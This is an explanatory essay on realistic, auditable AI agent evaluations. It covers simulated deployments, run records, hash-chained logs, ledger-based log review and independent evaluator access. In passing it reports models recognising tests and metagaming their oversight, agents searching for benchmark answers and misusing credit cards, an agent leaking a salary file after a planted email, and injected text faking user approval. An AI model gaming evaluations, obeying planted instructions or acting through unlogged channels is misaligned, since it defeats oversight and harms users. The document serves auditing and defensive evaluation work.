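Repeatable tests need an environment that stays the same, but real offices change. Stopping the clock, blocking outside mail and restoring the same 40 messages make runs easier to compare but also make the mailbox less believable. A snapshot also becomes less convincing over time because its software falls out of date and newer models learn about published benchmarks in training.

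Some changes can improve realism without making runs less repeatable. The clock can start at a fixed date and run normally. New mail can arrive according to a saved schedule, and the mailbox can contain months of consistent history, like the user profiles in OSWorld 2.0. Simulated services are harder to make realistic. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for calculating hashes and similar details, and let it roll back and correct a reply when GPT-6 Astra pointed out a mistake, but GPT-6 Astra still recognized many of the results as invented.

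*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which starts from real use. OpenAI takes conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next response. OpenAI counts the harmful responses to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check that estimate against real traffic.

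Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare awareness in these simulated deployments, in real conversations and in traditional tests. They measured it in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Detection*: a separate copy of the model reads the transcript and calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| *Stated awareness*: the model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
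| *Metagaming*: the model reasons about how someone will oversee or score it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The separate copy often recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

The main version of the method generates only one response, so it avoids most of the difficulty of simulating an environment. To test agents, which need working tools, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees and had a language model simulate the tool results. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time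 when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so a stronger model might still notice differences.

Realistic conversations also don't guarantee accurate predictions. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also point out that a sample of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

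Attacks like the planted email are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample of office work might not contain one. With the users' permission, a tester could add the email to an isolated copy of a real working day. The agent would see real history and colleagues, and only the attack would be invented. But once the agent started moving messages and sending replies, the tester would still have to simulate how the mailbox changed and how people responded.

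## What an auditor needs to check a result

Suppose a developer reports that its office agent leaked a salary file in one of 500 runs of a mailbox test. An outside auditor needs to establish that the developer tested the model and environment it describes, that the logged actions happened, that the scorer judged them correctly, and that the report includes every run. Each of these requires different evidence, and a developer that didn't save it during the test usually can't produce it afterwards.

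### The evidence for each question

The environment is the easiest part to verify. With the image and its digest, the auditor can confirm that the mailbox on file is the one listed in the record. The record should also include the scaffold's version, its instructions to the model, and the memory and time limits, since any of these can change the score.

The record also has to link these files to the run. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested such a link in QuantHarness, a system in which agents write trading strategies. In 14 runs, they swapped the strategy after a reviewing model had approved it but before the system stored it as final. An identity check caught all 14 swaps, but with the check turned off, the system stored all 14 substitutes as final.

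A hosted model is harder to verify because its customers see only a name and perhaps a fingerprint. An outside auditor has to either trust the provider about which weights produced the responses or get access to the provider's systems.

The auditor needs the full trajectory to establish what the agent did and, ideally, a second source such as the mail server's log. Replaying the run can then show that the recorded actions lead to the recorded outcome. The trajectory should include the original text of anything the scaffold later summarized. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. An auditor who saw only a summary might conclude that nobody had told the office agent to keep files inside the company.

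Shah and Kathrotia also describe a study that checked existing agent logs against safety rules and found that they rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. An auditor couldn't tell from such a log whether the user approved the forwarding before or after it happened.

The record should also include rollbacks, because a restored run can differ from a fresh one in a way that the transcript doesn't show. Model servers store working data from a conversation to avoid processing the same text again. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, data left over from an abandoned branch changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't contain the text from that branch.

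To check the scoring, an auditor needs the scorer's code, the name and prompt of any judge model, and the final state of the mailbox. The auditor can then rescore the stored runs and read some of them to look for leaks that the scorer missed.

An auditor cannot tell from the reported runs whether others were left out. Suppose an agent leaks in one of every 200 runs on average. A batch of 200 has a 37% chance of showing no leak, but a developer that runs three batches has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. The auditor therefore needs a list of every run, in which the testing software records each run before it starts and adds the outcome when it ends. The auditor can also use the list to account for crashed runs. If 483 of 500 runs finished, with one leak, and 17 crashed, the reported rate is 0.2%, but it could have been as high as 3.6% if all 17 crashed runs would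 have leaked.

### A sample run record

The entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the mailbox test | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Number 137 of 500, registered before the batch started | No missing runs |
| Model | Exact name and version, temperature 1, server fingerprint, date of the run | The stated model |
| Scaffold | Code version, hash of the system prompt and tool descriptions | The stated setup |
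| Environment | Digests of the office machine and mail server images, identifier of the starting snapshot, clock set to 9:00 on June 11 | The stated environment |
| Limits | 2 GB of memory guaranteed, 6 GB maximum, 30 seconds per command, 120 steps | The stated environment |
| Network | Self-hosted mail server only | The stated environment; what the agent could reach |
| Trajectory | 44 model responses with all tool calls, results and times, including text later summarized | What the agent did |
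| Snapshots | At the start, before the agent opened the planted email, and at the end | What the agent did |
| Restores and retries | None | Whether this was one uninterrupted run |
| Independent log | Mail server's list of sent messages | Whether the recorded actions happened |
| Score | Unsafe; scorer version 2.1; version 2.0 had scored it safe | Correct scoring |
| Ending | Agent reported that it had finished; no errors | Correct scoring; no missing runs |
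| Integrity | Hash of the previous record, signature | No later changes |

The earlier score matters because version 2.0 of the scorer missed a leak. An auditor who saw only the newest score would not know that other results from version 2.0 may also be too low.

### How hash chains reveal changes

A developer that found an embarrassing run could edit its record before the auditor arrived. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

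1. The scaffold writes the first entry, "Listed inbox, 40 messages", and computes its hash, which might begin 7c2a.
2. It writes the second entry, "Opened message 26", adds the first hash to it, and hashes the two together to get e91b.
3. It adds e91b to the third entry, "Forwarded salary file to outside address", and gets 40d8. Each later entry includes the hash before it in the same way.
4. At the end of the run, the software signs the last hash and the number of entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create it.
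5. The developer sends the signed hash to someone outside the company.

The auditor later recomputes all the hashes. If someone has changed the recipient in the third entry, its hash will no longer be 40d8, and no later hash will match either. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain. Removing entries from the end leaves a chain that still looks valid, but its last hash and length will differ from the signed ones.

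The developer holds the private key, so without the fifth step it could edit an entry, recompute every hash and sign the result again. An outside copy of the original hash would expose the change. Shah and Kathrotia leave this threat out of their design. They assume that nobody has taken over the scaffold and that the operator can't rewrite the stored records.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the scaffold wrote it. If a faulty mail tool reports the wrong recipient, the chain preserves the wrong recipient. An attacker may also plant text that imitates a record, such as a line in an email saying the user approved a transfer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line caused a simple check of the text's origin to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

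Shah and Kathrotia have the scaffold's code, not the model, write each log entry, and they keep the log where the agent can't change it. When a coding agent's scaffold runs inside the sandbox, this means putting the recorder outside the sandbox. Under their design, an agent may still act through a channel that nobody logs, and an attacker may still flood the log with events.

### Finding the evidence in a large log

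Published logs can reveal faults that do not show in the scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Its published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person around 60 working years to read. The team searched the logs with language models and found agents that looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards when booking flights.

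An auditor may also have to search the same runs several times, because new questions come up after an incident. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) tested whether a short summary could replace the full trajectory in these searches. One model reads each run once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, without being given the rules to check. Later, a second model receives the ledger and one rule and rates how suspicious the run is.

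The researchers used 900 stored runs from three benchmarks. They measured accuracy as the chance that a rule-breaking run got a higher rating than a compliant one, so guessing would score 0.5. On rules that combine several facts, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full trajectory. A 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.713 with the full trajectory.

Most of that gain came from a rule that would suit the mailbox test: the agent must not email anyone whose address the user didn't mention. The smaller model scored 0.840 on this rule with the ledger and 0.591 without it. The ledger lists each action beside its recipient in about 1,100 tokens, while the median full run was 27,800 tokens long. When the smaller model first listed the relevant actions in the full trajectory, the researchers no longer detected a significant difference between using the ledger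 and not using it, but the model had to make a new list for every rule.

Ledgers also reduced the number of tokens needed for repeated checks. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per run, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger than with rereading.

The method did worse when the evidence was in long outputs or in the text of a message. In computer-use runs, the ledger scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full trajectory. On two rules about the contents of messages and unrequested actions, the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full trajectory. In the mailbox test, a ledger might record that the agent replied to an auditor but omit that it pasted the salaries into the reply. Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the full trajectories and having a person read them before any serious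 decision. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

How a developer arranges its files also affects what an auditor can do with them. Mao and colleagues gave a language model 44 run records from QuantHarness and asked it to find particular evidence and replay the decisions. The model had the same limit on lookups for each version of the records.

| What the auditing model received | Evidence it located exactly | Successful replays |
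|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The replays reran each strategy's tests and used the reviewer's saved recommendation to reconstruct whether the system should have accepted the strategy. The sharp drop to zero is partly due to the scoring, which counted a replay as a success only if it met several conditions at once. An auditor with more time might also recover more from the unarranged files. Still, a folder of 500 unlabeled mailbox logs could be of little use to an auditor even if it contained all the necessary information.

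### Reasons for withholding records

The salaries in the mailbox test are invented and can be made public, but a test built from real office work contains personal data. The developer can hash each field separately and build the chain from those hashes. It can then remove the real salaries from the auditor's copy and leave their hashes in place, so the auditor can still verify the chain.

Ordinary hashes protect short pieces of data only weakly. Someone who knows roughly what an employee earns could hash every likely salary and see which result matches the recorded hash. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, so nobody without the key can test a guess. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for sensitive identifiers and keeping the full text in encrypted or access-controlled storage.

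If an agent writes a working cyberattack during a run, the transcript may be too dangerous to publish. The developer can publish only the outcome and a hash of the transcript, and let an auditor read the transcript itself on a secure machine. A second auditor can later use the hash to confirm that both read the same transcript.

Developers also keep test tasks secret so that future models don't learn them in training. They can publish a hash of the whole task set before the test, show the tasks to the auditor, and release the tasks when they are no longer in use. Anyone can then check that the released tasks match the hash. A match doesn't show that the tasks were good, so the auditor still needs to read them.

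Once a provider retires a hosted model, the stored runs become the main evidence, because the auditor can still rescore and replay them. If the provider keeps the old weights, it could also let auditors run the model internally.

Storage is a serious obstacle only for snapshots. A trajectory of 28,000 tokens takes up roughly 100 kilobytes, so 500 of them fit in about 50 megabytes. Saving 2 GB of memory after each of 40 turns in all 500 runs would take 40 terabytes. Storing only the changes between snapshots would take much less space. The developer could also keep only the snapshots from every unsafe run and a random sample of the others. The sample should be random because a developer choosing by hand might keep the runs that look best.

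### Who has seen the records

The transcripts from UK AISI's July 2026 incident contained information about the real people whom Mythos 5 had targeted. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organization could analyze the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their published results on the unredacted transcripts. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

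One question was whether Mythos 5 had good evidence that the maintainer was real. That evidence includes his name, his other projects and his online activity, but the published excerpts replace such details with placeholders. So a reader can follow the argument but needs someone with fuller access to confirm it.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) quotes the terms. The six METR researchers get company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly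 whether it considers a redaction justified.

An early test of such access came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had described in October. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that the conclusions rest largely on hidden evidence, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence contains.

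OpenAI's terms have also changed. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol took place under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

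Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

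Under one of the terms, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Written records therefore matter even to an auditor inside the company. Suppose an employee mentions that the team discarded a batch of 200 mailbox runs. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, the auditor could report only that OpenAI had declined. A complete list of runs would let the auditor establish the omission independently.

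### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists reproducibility among its aims and divides the draft into parts on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

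Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations out of scope. It says that many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations, but that these evaluations raise further issues, including scaffold design and sandbox configuration. It refers readers to other documents on these issues, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR.

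The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about individual runs. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and to supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs, which can be trajectories. The office can ask for more. Five runs chosen at random from 500 would have only a 1% chance of including the single leak. Developers also agree to supply any trajectory that matters to understanding a risk, which should include the leak if their scorer detected it.
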